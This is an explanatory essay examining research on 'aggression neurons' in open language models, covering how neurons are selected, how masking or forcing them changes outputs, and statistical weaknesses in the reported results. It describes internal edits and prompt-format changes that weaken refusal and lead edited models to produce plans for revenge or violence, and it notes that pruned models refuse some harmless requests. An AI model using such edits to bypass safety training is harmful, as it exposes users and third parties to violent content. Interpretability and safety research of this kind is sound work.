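# Aggression neurons in large language models: the evidence for localisation and the limits of neuron editing

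## What a neuron is, what counts as aggression, and what localisation would mean

Aggression neurons are units in a large language model that researchers select because they respond more to aggressive text than to other text. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) asked whether such neurons directly control a model's aggression. They edited the selected neurons in four open models, and in one model the share of aggressive answers rose by 33 percentage points.

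Whether this large effect shows that aggression is localised in those neurons depends on what a neuron is, which sense of "aggression" is meant, and what it would mean for any behaviour to be localised.

### The feed-forward block as a sum over neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Both parts add their outputs to the token's vector.

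The feed-forward block contains a wide hidden layer, and a neuron is one unit of that hidden layer. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, write the block's output as a sum with one term for each neuron:

MLP(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

Here x is the vector that enters the block, kᵢ and vᵢ are fixed vectors learned in training, and σ is a nonlinear function. The product kᵢ · x measures how well the input matches the pattern the neuron responds to. Applying σ to this product gives the neuron's activation, mᵢ, which is a single number for each token. The neuron adds mᵢ times vᵢ to the residual stream. Recent models such as Llama and Mistral use gated units, which multiply σ(kᵢ · x) by a second product, wᵢ · x, but the sum keeps the same form.

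Because kᵢ and vᵢ are fixed after training, editing a neuron in a running model means changing mᵢ. Masking sets mᵢ to zero, forced activation holds it at a chosen value (such as the neuron's average on aggressive text), and damping scales it down.

Masking a neuron by setting its activation to zero does not always make the words its vector favours less likely. Yang and colleagues found that about half of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B had a negative average activation on their prompts. A neuron with a negative activation subtracts its vector from the residual stream, so masking it removes the subtraction. If the vector favours hostile words, masking that neuron makes them slightly more likely.

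Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total, and Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with 18,944 each, or 530,432. Editing 1% of the neurons in a model of this size therefore changes roughly 5,000 of them, and editing 10% changes roughly 50,000. Lee and colleagues worked in this range, so the "few neurons" in their subtitle are a small proportion of the total but still a large number.

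### Four things that studies call aggression

Researchers who study toxic language have never agreed on what they are measuring. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) points out that they have applied the labels "toxic", "hateful", "offensive" and "abusive" to effectively the same data. A common definition of toxic speech is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. This definition is about manners, so it leaves out a polite explanation of how to hurt somebody.

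Work on aggression neurons has the same problem. The term refers to at least four different things, all of which appear in the study by Lee and colleagues.

One meaning of aggression is hostile text in the input. To find their neurons, Lee and colleagues ran a million synthetic texts with high toxicity scores through each model, then a million with low scores, and recorded which neurons fired. This shows how neurons respond when the model reads hostile text, but not what the model would write on its own.

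Aggression can also mean an angry tone in the output. When asked to express its inner anger to the maximum, the unedited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote several paragraphs in capitals about being treated as a servant. The reply is rude, but it doesn't give anyone the means to do harm.

A third sense of aggression is compliance with a violent request. Many of the 75 test questions prompt the model to plan revenge or punishment. In the examples that Lee and colleagues print, the edited models answer with orderly numbered plans, some with a disclaimer, that read more like a consultant's report than a threat.

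In its broadest sense, "aggression" means harmfulness in general. *SEDATE* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2026) looks for aggression neurons in several languages, but it builds its "aggressive" corpus from a dataset of harmful questions and judges success by how safe the model's answers are. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (Beniwal and Singh, 2026) uses "toxicity" in a similarly broad sense. It locates toxicity by comparing activations on toxic and neutral prompts, then measures it with two safety classifiers whose categories include privacy violations and self-harm.

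Hostile input, an angry tone, compliance with an aggressive request and a harmful answer do not always occur together. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "how to kill the lights in my room?", which contains a violent verb but asks for nothing violent. If a user puts an insult before the question, the input is hostile, but a model that replies "use the switch by the door" is not aggressive in any sense. A model that complains about the insult before answering is aggressive only in tone. If the user instead asks politely how to let down a neighbour's tyres and the model gives a friendly list of steps, it has complied with a mildly aggressive request, though neither of them used harsh language. If the model cheerfully gives out the neighbour's private phone number, the answer is harmful but not aggressive.

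In the central study, Lee and colleagues selected neurons by the first meaning, hostile text in the input. They then scored the edits by instructing another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether a reply showed "aggression or harmful behavior". That instruction combines the other three meanings. A neuron can detect hostile text very well and still play no part in whether the model provides a plan for revenge.

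### Refusal, and why it gets in the way

Refusal is the habit of declining harmful requests, which developers train into a model after its main training. It accounts for much of what a test like the one above measures. Before any editing, the judge rated between 1% and 8% of each model's answers as aggressive, and typical replies to the revenge questions were refusals with some advice about counselling or the law. An edit that damages refusal will raise that percentage even if it doesn't strengthen any hostile tendency in the model. Similarly, a model that declines everything will look as if it has lost its aggression.

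There is good evidence that refusing a request is separate from recognising it as harmful. Zhao and colleagues compared internal states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the special tokens that close the user's turn in the chat format. The states grouped by whether the instruction was harmful at the first point, and by whether the model was going to refuse at the second. Leaving out the closing tokens cut Llama-3-Instruct's refusal rate on the same harmful instructions from 96% to 58.9%.

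They also found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, where a direction is a weighted combination of many units treated as a single quantity. Pushing the residual stream along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether the models judged the instructions harmful.

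*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) extends the finding to GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and reports a cosine of 0.16 between the two directions (0 would mean they were entirely separate). Across four models, refusal tracked harm in two and broader moral content in a third, while the result for the fourth was unclear, so an edit that breaks refusal in one model may not break it in another.

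Producing harmful text seems to be a third ability. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights to zero. They edited single weights, which are much smaller units than neurons. The models could still recognise harmful requests, refuse them and explain the risks, but they produced far less harmful content, even after the researchers had disabled refusal. The pruned models also became more cautious and refused some harmless requests, so the abilities aren't completely separate.

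Refusals can also distort the toxicity measurement. In two of Beniwal and Singh's models, editing the attention layers raised measured toxicity by 4.6 and 3.6 percentage points. They suggest that the edit triggered refusals, which the safety classifiers then scored as toxic. This explanation is a guess, but a rise of that size is a good reason to read the models' actual answers.

### Four properties to test

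To say that aggression is localised in a set of neurons is to make several claims at once, and each needs its own evidence.

| Property | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | The neurons fire mostly on aggressive text, including text from new sources | They fire just as much on calm text about the same topics |
| Necessity | Masking them reduces aggression by more than masking random neurons does | Aggression stays the same or rises |
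| Sufficiency | Changing them produces fluent aggressive text where there was none | Nothing happens, or the text falls apart |
| Specificity | Little else changes, and random neurons do not give the same result | Refusal, fluency or unrelated abilities shift as well |

Selectivity is the easiest form of evidence to obtain and the weakest, because it is only a correlation. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) illustrates how little selectivity can mean. The study identified neurons that appeared selective for a grammatical role, such as the agent of an action or its time, and disabled them. Disabling the "time" neurons lowered performance on time by 2.4% to 4.9%. Disabling the "location" and "manner" neurons had almost no effect, and in one of the larger models, performance on agents improved by 14.4% without the "agent" neurons. The researchers trained the models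 further after disabling the neurons, which gave the models a chance to recover. This could hide how much the models had relied on those neurons, but it does not explain why one of them improved.

Necessity requires removing the neurons, and the result needs a baseline, since removing thousands of units from any network does some damage. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build the baseline into the definition. They study circuits, meaning subsets of a model's parts that are responsible for a behaviour, and calculate:

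necessity = (accuracy without random units − accuracy without the circuit) ÷ accuracy of the intact model

The random units match the circuit in number and type. A positive score means that removing the circuit does more harm than removing the random units. Similarly, if aggression neurons are necessary for aggression, masking them should lower it. In some of Lee and colleagues' runs, masking the supposed aggression neurons made the model more aggressive, which is evidence against necessity, however large the change.

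Sufficiency has two meanings in this literature. In the strict sense, the selected units are sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers switch off all the others. Orgad and colleagues say that their weights fail this test, because a model reduced to those weights alone collapses. In the looser sense, units are sufficient if changing them is enough to produce the effect. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) applies this sense to grammar, counting a component as sufficient if altering its activations has roughly the same effect as swapping a singular subject for a plural one. Forcing aggression neurons to activate tests sufficiency only in the looser sense.

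Many apparently successful results are weak on specificity. Li and Subramani measured how much more a task's performance drops when the model loses that task's own circuit than when it loses the circuits of other tasks. For circuits made of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the gap was 0.7 percentage points under one method of finding them and 5.4 under another. Most of these circuits were necessary for their own task, but those found by the first method were about equally necessary for other tasks.

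Circuits made of individual neurons did much better in this respect, but they varied from one example to the next. In a typical example, only about 4% of the neurons that mattered belonged to the set that recurred across the task. A set of aggression neurons averaged over a million texts might likewise not describe any particular aggressive reply very well.

### Three pictures of where a behaviour could be

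The simplest possibility is a small dedicated set of neurons, and such sets do exist. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". They measured the effect of edits by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities for the next token stay the same and grows as they change. Masking the six gave a median of 4.99, while masking six random neurons left most predictions almost unchanged. The six also passed the strict sufficiency test. With only these six of the 86,016 neurons in the same layers left on, plus four neurons that are active on nearly everything, the median was 0.053.

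If aggression worked like this, masking a handful of neurons would remove it without affecting the rest of the model. But the choice of a word after "an" is close to the most favourable case for localisation. Groups of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the prompts that Shilov and colleagues tested, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Most of the groups they classified dealt with stock phrases or the suppression of a particular token. Aggression has no single correct next word, and it can run through a whole answer. Shilov and colleagues warn that their method misses things, so not finding a group for some behaviour would not prove that none exists.

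Redundancy means that several largely separate sets of neurons can each produce the same effect. The six neurons in the "an" group show this on a smaller scale. With the other neurons in those layers off, removing any one of the six left the average divergence at 0.06 or 0.07, so each would look dispensable if tested alone. Removing two particular members together raised it to 0.65, and removing a third as well raised it to 2.20.

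Removing a whole set of selected neurons can also have little effect if other neurons carry the same information. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) selected between 53 and 92 units that help distinguish machine-written from human text. For five of the six text generators, neutralising these units lowered the detector's accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points, which is close to the effect of neutralising random units. The detector could draw on 9,216 units, and thousands of them carried much the same information. The units appear to be entries in the outputs of BERT's layers rather than feed-forward neurons in the sense used here, and the test concerned a separate classifier trained on them. Aggression neurons that are redundant in this way could pass a forced-activation test and fail a masking test, and a different selection rule might select another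 set that works equally well.

The last possibility is a widely distributed mechanism, in which very many neurons each contribute a little. Yang and colleagues found one for toxicity when they studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO reduced the contribution to toxicity of 53% of neurons and increased that of the other 47%. Toxic output fell because the decreases outweighed the increases. If aggression is spread out in this way, masking the 5,000 highest-scoring neurons removes only part of what produces it, along with whatever else those neurons do.

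## Finding neurons that respond to aggressive text

Researchers select aggression neurons using two bodies of text (corpora), one aggressive and one not, and a selection rule, a formula that scores how differently each neuron responds to them. The choice of corpora and rule matters because, with hundreds of thousands of neurons to pick from, some will respond differently to almost any two corpora.

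### Aggression activation probability entropy

Lee and colleagues used a score called aggression activation probability entropy (AAPE). They adapted it from a method that Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Language-Specific Neurons* for finding neurons that respond mainly to one or two human languages. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run both corpora through the model and count the tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero.
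2. Divide each count by the number of tokens in that corpus, which gives two firing rates.
3. Divide each rate by the sum of the two, so that the results add up to 1.
4. Take the entropy of the resulting pair.

If *a* and *n* are the normalised rates on aggressive and non-aggressive text, then:

AAPE = −(a ln a + n ln n)

Entropy measures how even the two rates are. It ranges from zero, when the neuron fires on only one corpus, to ln 2, about 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), when it fires equally often on both. Lee and colleagues selected the neurons with the lowest entropy.

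Suppose that a neuron fires on 30% of the tokens in the aggressive corpus and 2% in the other corpus. Dividing each rate by their sum, 0.32, gives 0.9375 and 0.0625, and the score is about 0.234 nats. The neuron looks like a good candidate for an aggression neuron.

A second neuron has rates of 0.0003 and 0.00002, which normalise to the same pair, so it also scores 0.234 even though it is inactive on 99.97% of aggressive tokens. A third neuron fires on 2% of aggressive tokens and 30% of non-aggressive ones, and it scores 0.234 too, because swapping *a* and *n* leaves the formula unchanged. AAPE therefore doesn't depend on how often a neuron fires overall, or on which corpus it fires on more.

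The first of these gaps puts neurons that rarely fire at the top of the ranking. A neuron that fires once in the aggressive corpus and never in the other scores zero, the best possible result. A neuron that fires at a rate of 0.90 in the aggressive corpus and 0.30 in the other scores 0.562, which is much worse, even though its rates differ by 0.60.

Tang and colleagues guarded against this with a second filter. After taking the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, they kept only those whose firing rate for at least one language passed the 95th percentile of all firing rates, which was 0.515 in LLaMA-2-70B. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied the same method to programming languages, with a threshold of 0.554 for Llama-3.1-8B. None of the three neurons above would pass either threshold. The 2025 paper also warns that the results depend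 heavily on where the thresholds are set. Lee and colleagues describe no such threshold, and adding one would introduce another arbitrary choice.

Lee and colleagues write that the lowest scores mark "aggression neurons" or "non-aggression neurons", so a low score alone may not show which corpus a neuron responds to more. A set that mixes the two is hard to interpret, because masking a neuron that responds to peaceful text is a different experiment from masking one that responds to threats. Basu and colleagues avoid this problem by also requiring the neuron to fire more often on the aggressive corpus.

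### Why zero is an awkward cut-off

AAPE counts a neuron as on if its activation is above zero and off otherwise. This made more sense for older models, whose neurons could not have negative activations. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes two kinds of neuron that this rule misses. One kind is positive on every language but much more strongly positive on one. The other is negative on every language, with activations on one language clearly different from the rest. In both cases the neuron fires at nearly the same rate across languages, so its entropy is high and it looks unselective.

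When the researchers compared full distributions of activation values instead of firing rates, 63% to 72% of the neurons they found for English had a negative average on English text. This may help explain why Tang and colleagues found only 836 English neurons in LLaMA-2-70B, compared with about 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages. They suspected that a model trained mostly on English needs fewer special neurons for it, but their method counted only activations above zero, so it may also have missed many English neurons. Nobody has run the same comparison on aggressive text, but a neuron whose activation falls to zero or below when the model reads a threat would be just as easy to miss.

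A neuron in a gated unit usually counts as firing when the first of its two factors, the gate σ(kᵢ · x), is positive. But if the second factor is negative, the neuron subtracts its vector from the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gate is positive about 25% of the time, and the full product about 50% of the time. Using the sign of the full product instead doesn't solve the problem, because firing rates then cluster around 50% for every language and entropy barely distinguishes one neuron from another.

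### What else differed between the two corpora

Even a perfect score would show only that a neuron separates the two corpora the researchers chose. Lee and colleagues generated their texts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They seeded the aggressive texts with 574 sentences from AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful content for testing safety-trained models. The seeds for the non-aggressive texts came from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations about emotional situations, and were limited to eight positive emotions, such as joy, gratitude and pride.

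Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, then scored the texts. Lee and colleagues kept the million highest-scoring texts as the aggressive corpus and the million lowest-scoring texts as the other. They fed each text to the models in chat format, as the model's answer to a user. In the aggressive corpus, the user asked for the most aggressive or violent words and actions, and in the other corpus, for the most peaceful or positive ones.

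Aggression is therefore only one of several differences between the corpora, and a neuron that tracks any of the others could get an excellent score:

| What differs | Aggressive corpus | Non-aggressive corpus | A neuron that could score well by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Harmful acts and threats | Personal experiences | One that responds to weapons, including in a museum catalogue |
| Emotion | Mostly negative | Eight positive emotions | One that responds to any unhappy text, such as a letter of condolence |
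| Genre | Statements in the style of a harmful-content benchmark | Text in the style of friendly conversation | One that responds to commands, including those in a recipe |
| User's request | Asks for aggression or violence | Asks for peace or positivity | One that keeps track of what the user asked for |

The difference in requests is the easiest to overlook. Attention carries information from the user's request to every later token, so a neuron could stay active throughout the aggressive texts because of the preceding request. It might also stay active if the model politely refused.

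The toxicity filter makes the problem worse in one respect, because it keeps only the extremes. It removes texts such as a calm report of an assault or a friendly message full of swearing, which would best show whether a neuron responds to hostility or to something that usually comes with it.

Matched pairs are a better design. Beniwal and Singh used ParaDetox, a dataset that pairs each toxic sentence with a non-toxic version that keeps the meaning, so topic and genre stay roughly constant. But the sentences in each pair differ mostly in wording, which makes them best suited to finding neurons that respond to rudeness. They would not help much in finding neurons that respond to a polite plan for revenge, the kind of answer that many of Lee and colleagues' test questions invite.

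### Scoring neurons by the strength of their response

Some rules use the size of the activation and not only its sign. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) treated each neuron as a toxicity detector. They took 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences from Jigsaw, a dataset of Wikipedia comments with toxicity labels. For each sentence, they recorded the neuron's highest value on any token, before the nonlinear function σ. They counted the outputs of all linear layers outside attention as neurons, a wider set than the hidden units of the feed-forward block.

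They then calculated the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic sentence gives the neuron a higher value than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A detector that performs at chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. An earlier version of the method used the area under the precision-recall curve, whose chance level depends on the proportion of toxic sentences.

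AUROC addresses both of AAPE's problems. A neuron that responds more to non-toxic text scores below 0.5, so it is easy to identify, and neurons that rarely fire lose their advantage. For illustration, suppose that every sentence has 30 tokens, that a neuron fires independently on each, and that a sentence's score depends only on whether the neuron fires at least once. The neuron with rates of 0.30 and 0.02 would then have an AUROC of about 0.77, while the one with rates of 0.0003 and 0.00002 would have an AUROC of about 0.504, barely above chance.

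Suau and colleagues counted every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 as a toxicity expert. With 500 and 2,000 sentences, an uninformative neuron's AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.014, so roughly half of all uninformative neurons would qualify by chance. Their method weakens neurons in proportion to their score, which limits the harm from including these neurons, but the number of "experts" is a poor measure of how many neurons respond to toxicity. Taking the highest value in each sentence can also favour the corpus with longer sentences, because more tokens give more chances of a high value.

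A simpler method is to subtract a neuron's average activation on neutral text from its average on toxic text. Beniwal and Singh used this method and labelled the 10% of units with the largest absolute differences in each layer as toxic. These units seem to be entries in the output of a whole block, not hidden neurons. The 10% cutoff labels units as toxic even in a layer where activations hardly differ between toxic and neutral text. Using absolute differences also groups units whose activation rises on toxic text with those whose activation falls.

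A difference in means works well on the worked example. If both neurons have an activation of 1 when they fire and 0 otherwise, the common one has a difference of 0.28 and the rare one 0.00028. But the result depends on scale, so a neuron whose values are usually in the hundreds can show a large difference after a tiny relative change. A neuron with small values might separate the two corpora perfectly and still rank low. Tang and colleagues also tried an entropy score based on average activations, which distinguished languages less cleanly than firing rates did.

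### Scoring neurons by their effect on the output

All of these rules are based on when a neuron responds. Another approach is to examine vᵢ, the fixed vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained a toxicity probe, a linear classifier whose input was the last-layer residual stream of GPT-2-medium, averaged over each comment. The probe classified 94% of held-out Jigsaw comments correctly.

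The probe is a vector, so the researchers could measure its cosine similarity with every neuron's vector and select the 128 closest matches. They also checked which words each selected vector makes more likely. Many of the lists consist of swear words, but one neuron in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and another in layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". Unlike firing rates, these lists are direct evidence of what a neuron would contribute to the model's output.

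The main weakness of selecting neurons by similarity is that it ignores the activation, which must multiply a neuron's vector before the vector has any effect. Yang and colleagues looked at the 100 neurons in GPT-2-medium that best matched the probe and found that most had weakly negative activations, so they push slightly against toxic words. Selecting the highest similarities also misses neurons whose vectors point away from toxicity but favour toxic words when their activation is negative.

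Toxicity may also not be a single direction that a neuron can match. Yang and colleagues extracted three main directions from the vectors of 128 toxic-aligned neurons, to cover different aspects of toxicity. They found that 74.7% of value vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one of these directions and away from it on another. Similarity to a single probe averages over such conflicts. It also leaves out indirect effects, since a neuron in an early layer may matter mainly because its output affects later layers.

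Attribution methods are meant to measure a neuron's effect on the model's output. A common one is integrated gradients. The researcher picks a target, such as the log probability of a particular answer, and raises the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in small steps. At each step, the gradient measures how fast the target changes with the activation. Averaging the gradients and multiplying by the neuron's normal activation gives its score. With enough steps, the score equals the change in the target that masking only this neuron would cause.

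This makes attribution more than a test of selectivity, but attribution has two problems for aggression. First, it needs a target answer, and there are many ways to write a hostile reply, so neurons that score highly for one insult may only contribute to its particular wording. Second, redundant neurons, which can substitute for one another, may all get low scores.

Beniwal and Singh used gradients more coarsely, selecting layers where toxic inputs produced much larger gradients than neutral ones. These were early layers in TinyLlama and layers 19 to 23 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The size of a gradient shows how sensitive the model is at that point, but not whether the layer makes toxic output more or less likely.

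### Separating neurons that help from neurons that hinder

Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, argue that a model's performance depends on neurons that work against a behaviour as well as those that support it. Most selection rules look only for the supporting neurons. Their method, NeuronLLM, turns a task into multiple-choice questions with four options and applies integrated gradients to the probability of the correct option relative to the other three. The usual target, the probability of the correct option alone, would also select neurons that make all four options more likely, which doesn't help the model choose between them.

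The model might also pick the right answer because it happens to favour option B. To reduce the effect of lucky guesses, NeuronLLM runs each question three times, with the options in a different order each time, and adds up each neuron's scores. It labels the neurons with the highest totals for an example "good" and those with the lowest "bad". It then discards neurons that are good for some examples and bad for others, and combines the remaining scores across the task.

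Li and colleagues tested NeuronLLM on recognising names, dividing sentences into phrases, sentiment and commonsense reasoning, but not on aggression. Adapting it to aggression would be useful because a model's tendency to write something hostile probably depends on both neurons that favour hostility and neurons that favour refusal, which AAPE can't tell apart. The adaptation would need questions with, say, one hostile reply and three calm ones, so it would find neurons involved in choosing a hostile reply from a list, which may not be the ones involved in writing one. Li and colleagues also used only five examples per task to select neurons, which seems too few for something as varied as aggression.

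### Checking whether "aggression" is the right label

When a rule finds a neuron with a very good score, calling it an aggression neuron is a claim about which inputs activate it. The label is too broad if the neuron responds only to swearing, and too narrow if it responds to all negative emotion.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use the example of a neuron that fires on pictures of cats and dogs. They propose two checks on any measure of how well a label fits a neuron:

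- **Missing labels.** Start with the correct label and remove it from a random half of the inputs that have it. The label is now too narrow, so the score should fall.
- **Extra labels.** Add the label to random inputs until twice as many have it. The label is now too broad, so the score should fall again.

They ran both checks on 18 measures, using neurons from vision and language models as well as simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A measure passed if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons in every test. Only five passed clearly: correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, the F1-score and intersection over union. Intersection over union divides the number of inputs where the neuron is active and the label applies by the number where either is true. For the neuron above and six animal pictures, it gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and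 0.5 for "animal".

Two of the rules used to find toxic neurons failed the missing-labels check. When labels were removed, AUROC with the neuron as the classifier, as in the method of Suau and colleagues, fell for only 52.8% of real neurons, and the difference in mean activation fell for 59.8%. The inputs that keep the label still have high activations, while those that lose it join a much larger group of unlabelled inputs and barely change its average. Both measures therefore tend to accept labels that are too narrow. A neuron for negative emotion in general could get an excellent score as an "aggression" neuron, as long as other unhappy texts make up a small part of the data. In the corpora of Lee and colleagues, the non-aggressive texts were deliberately cheerful, so almost none of them could expose this mistake.

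AAPE was not among the 18 measures, but its result on the first check is easy to calculate. Suppose half of the aggressive texts are moved into the non-aggressive corpus. For the neuron with rates of 0.30 and 0.02, the score rises from 0.234 to 0.587 if the two corpora were originally the same size, which is a clear warning. If there were a hundred non-aggressive texts for every aggressive one, it rises only to 0.245. AAPE therefore has the same weakness when aggression is rare, as it is in most ordinary text.

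A high score also means less when aggressive text is rare. Suppose that 1% of the tokens a model reads are aggressive. The same neuron then fires on aggressive tokens that make up 0.3% of all tokens, and on other tokens that make up about 2%. Only around 13% of its firing is on aggressive text, even though its normalised rate was almost 94%.

Oikarinen and colleagues describe their checks as necessary but not sufficient, and also recommend testing a label on different data from the data that suggested it. This is very important when a search covers hundreds of thousands of neurons, because some will score highly by chance. New data can also reveal polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. For example, a neuron that fires on both threats and cricket scores would look selective for threats in any experiment that contained no cricket.

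### What selectivity can establish

AAPE selects the lowest-scoring 1% of neurons, so for Llama-3.1-8B it will return about 4,588 neurons whether the corpora contrast threats with gratitude or gardening with cookery. Selecting "aggression neurons" this way is therefore no evidence that a model has special machinery for aggression. More convincing evidence would be scores far lower than those from two random halves of the same corpus, and neurons that still respond differently to aggressive and non-aggressive text when tested on matched text from a new source.

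If the neurons passed such tests, it would be reasonable to conclude that their activations carry information about aggression. That would make them useful in a detector, which only needs a reliable signal. The tests would not show how the rest of the model uses the information. A neuron might fire on threats because it helps the model write hostile words, because it helps the model recognise a threat and refuse, or because it picks up a pattern that later layers hardly use. All three kinds of neuron could have the same AAPE, but masking the first should reduce aggression, masking the second should increase it, and masking the third should change little.

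## Switching aggression neurons off and on

Firing rates can't show what a neuron does, so Lee and colleagues edited the neurons they had selected and counted each model's aggressive answers. The largest effect was in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which became most aggressive when they switched the neurons off, a result that is hard to reconcile with the name "aggression neurons".

### Two edits, four models and 75 questions

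Lee and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models, which are models that developers have trained to follow requests in conversation: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. They varied three things:

- the method, which was either masking or forced activation
- the share of neurons, from 1% to 10%
- the layers, which were all layers, the bottom, the middle or the top

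Raising the percentage one point at a time gives up to 80 edited versions of each model. Lee and colleagues don't define the layer ranges, or say whether 10% in the middle layers means 10% of the neurons in those layers or 10% of all the neurons in the model. If each range is a third of the layers and the percentage applies within each range, editing 10% of the neurons in Qwen's middle layers changes about 18,000 neurons.

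For forced activation, Lee and colleagues held each neuron at its own average on the aggressive corpus. This can lower a neuron's activation on some tokens. If a neuron has an activation of 1 on 30% of aggressive tokens and 0 on the rest, it is held at 0.3 throughout, which is weaker than usual where it would have fired and stronger everywhere else.

If a neuron fires on only 0.03% of aggressive tokens, forced activation holds it at 0.0003, which is practically the same as masking it. Because AAPE tends to select neurons that rarely fire, forced activation and masking may hardly differ for some of the selected neurons.

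All four models use gated units, but the formula that Lee and colleagues give for a neuron has no gate. If their edit fixes the gate, the neuron's second factor still varies from token to token, so an "activated" neuron could add its vector on some tokens and subtract it on others.

The test consisted of 75 questions inspired by the Buss–Perry Aggression Questionnaire, which psychologists use to measure aggression in people. People taking the original rate statements about themselves, such as that they lose their temper easily. The test questions instead ask the model to describe, plan or express something hostile in situations such as a betrayal, an insult or an injury. Some ask for the most extreme answer, and others tell the model to ignore moral constraints. The score therefore measures how often a model complies with hostile requests and can't be compared with a person's score on the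 questionnaire.

Each model had the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and generated its answers deterministically, so the same edit always gives the same answers. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each answer as a violation or not. It was told to pass ungrammatical or illogical answers as long as they weren't aggressive. Lee and colleagues don't report comparing its labels with human ones.

### The results as numbers of questions

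Lee and colleagues give their results as rounded percentages. With 75 questions, each percentage corresponds to a whole number of answers:

| Model | Unedited | 95% interval | Highest after editing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% (2 of 75) | 0.7% to 9.2% | 36% (27 of 75) | 26.1% to 47.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% (6 of 75) | 3.7% to 16.4% | 19% (14 of 75) | 11.5% to 28.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 5% (4 of 75) | 2.1% to 12.9% | 15% (11 of 75) | 8.4% to 24.4% |
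| Phi-3.5-mini | 1% (1 of 75) | 0.2% to 7.2% | 5% (4 of 75) | 2.1% to 12.9% |

The abstract gives one figure for all four models, an increase of "up to 33%", but only Qwen rose by that much, and the figure is in percentage points. The other three models rose by 11, 10 and 4 points, or eight, seven and three questions.

The intervals use Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula when counts are small. The answers are deterministic, so the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, and each interval estimates how far the rate might move with another 75 questions of the same kind. The intervals are probably too narrow, because many of the questions are variations on a request for revenge and so provide less information than unrelated questions would.

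Qwen's two intervals are far apart, while the other models' intervals overlap. Overlap isn't enough to judge whether the edit had an effect, because each model answered the same questions before and after it. The right test is to count the questions whose label changed in each direction, then calculate how likely a split at least that uneven would be if both directions were equally likely.

Lee and colleagues don't publish results for each question, but their totals limit the possible p-values. For Llama, the p-value ranges from 0.008, if all six originally aggressive answers stayed aggressive and eight others became aggressive, to 0.12, if those six became harmless and 14 others became aggressive. The range is 0.016 to 0.12 for Mistral and 0.25 to 0.38 for Phi. For Qwen, the p-value is below 0.00001 in both cases.

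In the printed examples, the edited model complies with requests that the unedited model refuses, but its answers contain no insults or angry tone. When Lee and colleagues asked how to destroy an opponent, the unedited Qwen suggested negotiation or mediation, while the edited version listed ten measures, including violence, lawsuits and trade sanctions.

Some of these examples are unreliable. The edited answers printed for Phi and Mistral are identical word for word, although they are attributed to different models and different questions. At least one must be a mistake, which leaves Phi or Mistral without a genuine example in the paper. The paper also prints Qwen's answers at different settings under a question about punishing someone, but they use the wording of another question, about retribution against an adversary. These errors don't change the counts.

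### Picking the highest of 80 results

Each model's highest score is the maximum over up to 80 edits that Lee and colleagues tried, and the maximum of many noisy results is usually well above their average. The p-values above don't account for this, because they are calculated as if each score came from the only edit tried.

Suppose that editing Llama has no systematic effect. Each edit changes the wording of the answers arbitrarily, but every answer still has an 8% chance of being aggressive, as in the unedited model. A typical edit would then give six aggressive answers out of 75. But the highest count from 80 such edits would typically be 12, or 16%, making the model seem twice as aggressive. The highest count would have about a 17% chance of reaching at least 14, Llama's reported maximum.

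The same calculation gives about a 15% chance of matching Mistral's maximum and a 77% chance of matching Phi's. For Qwen, the chance of reaching 27 is practically zero.

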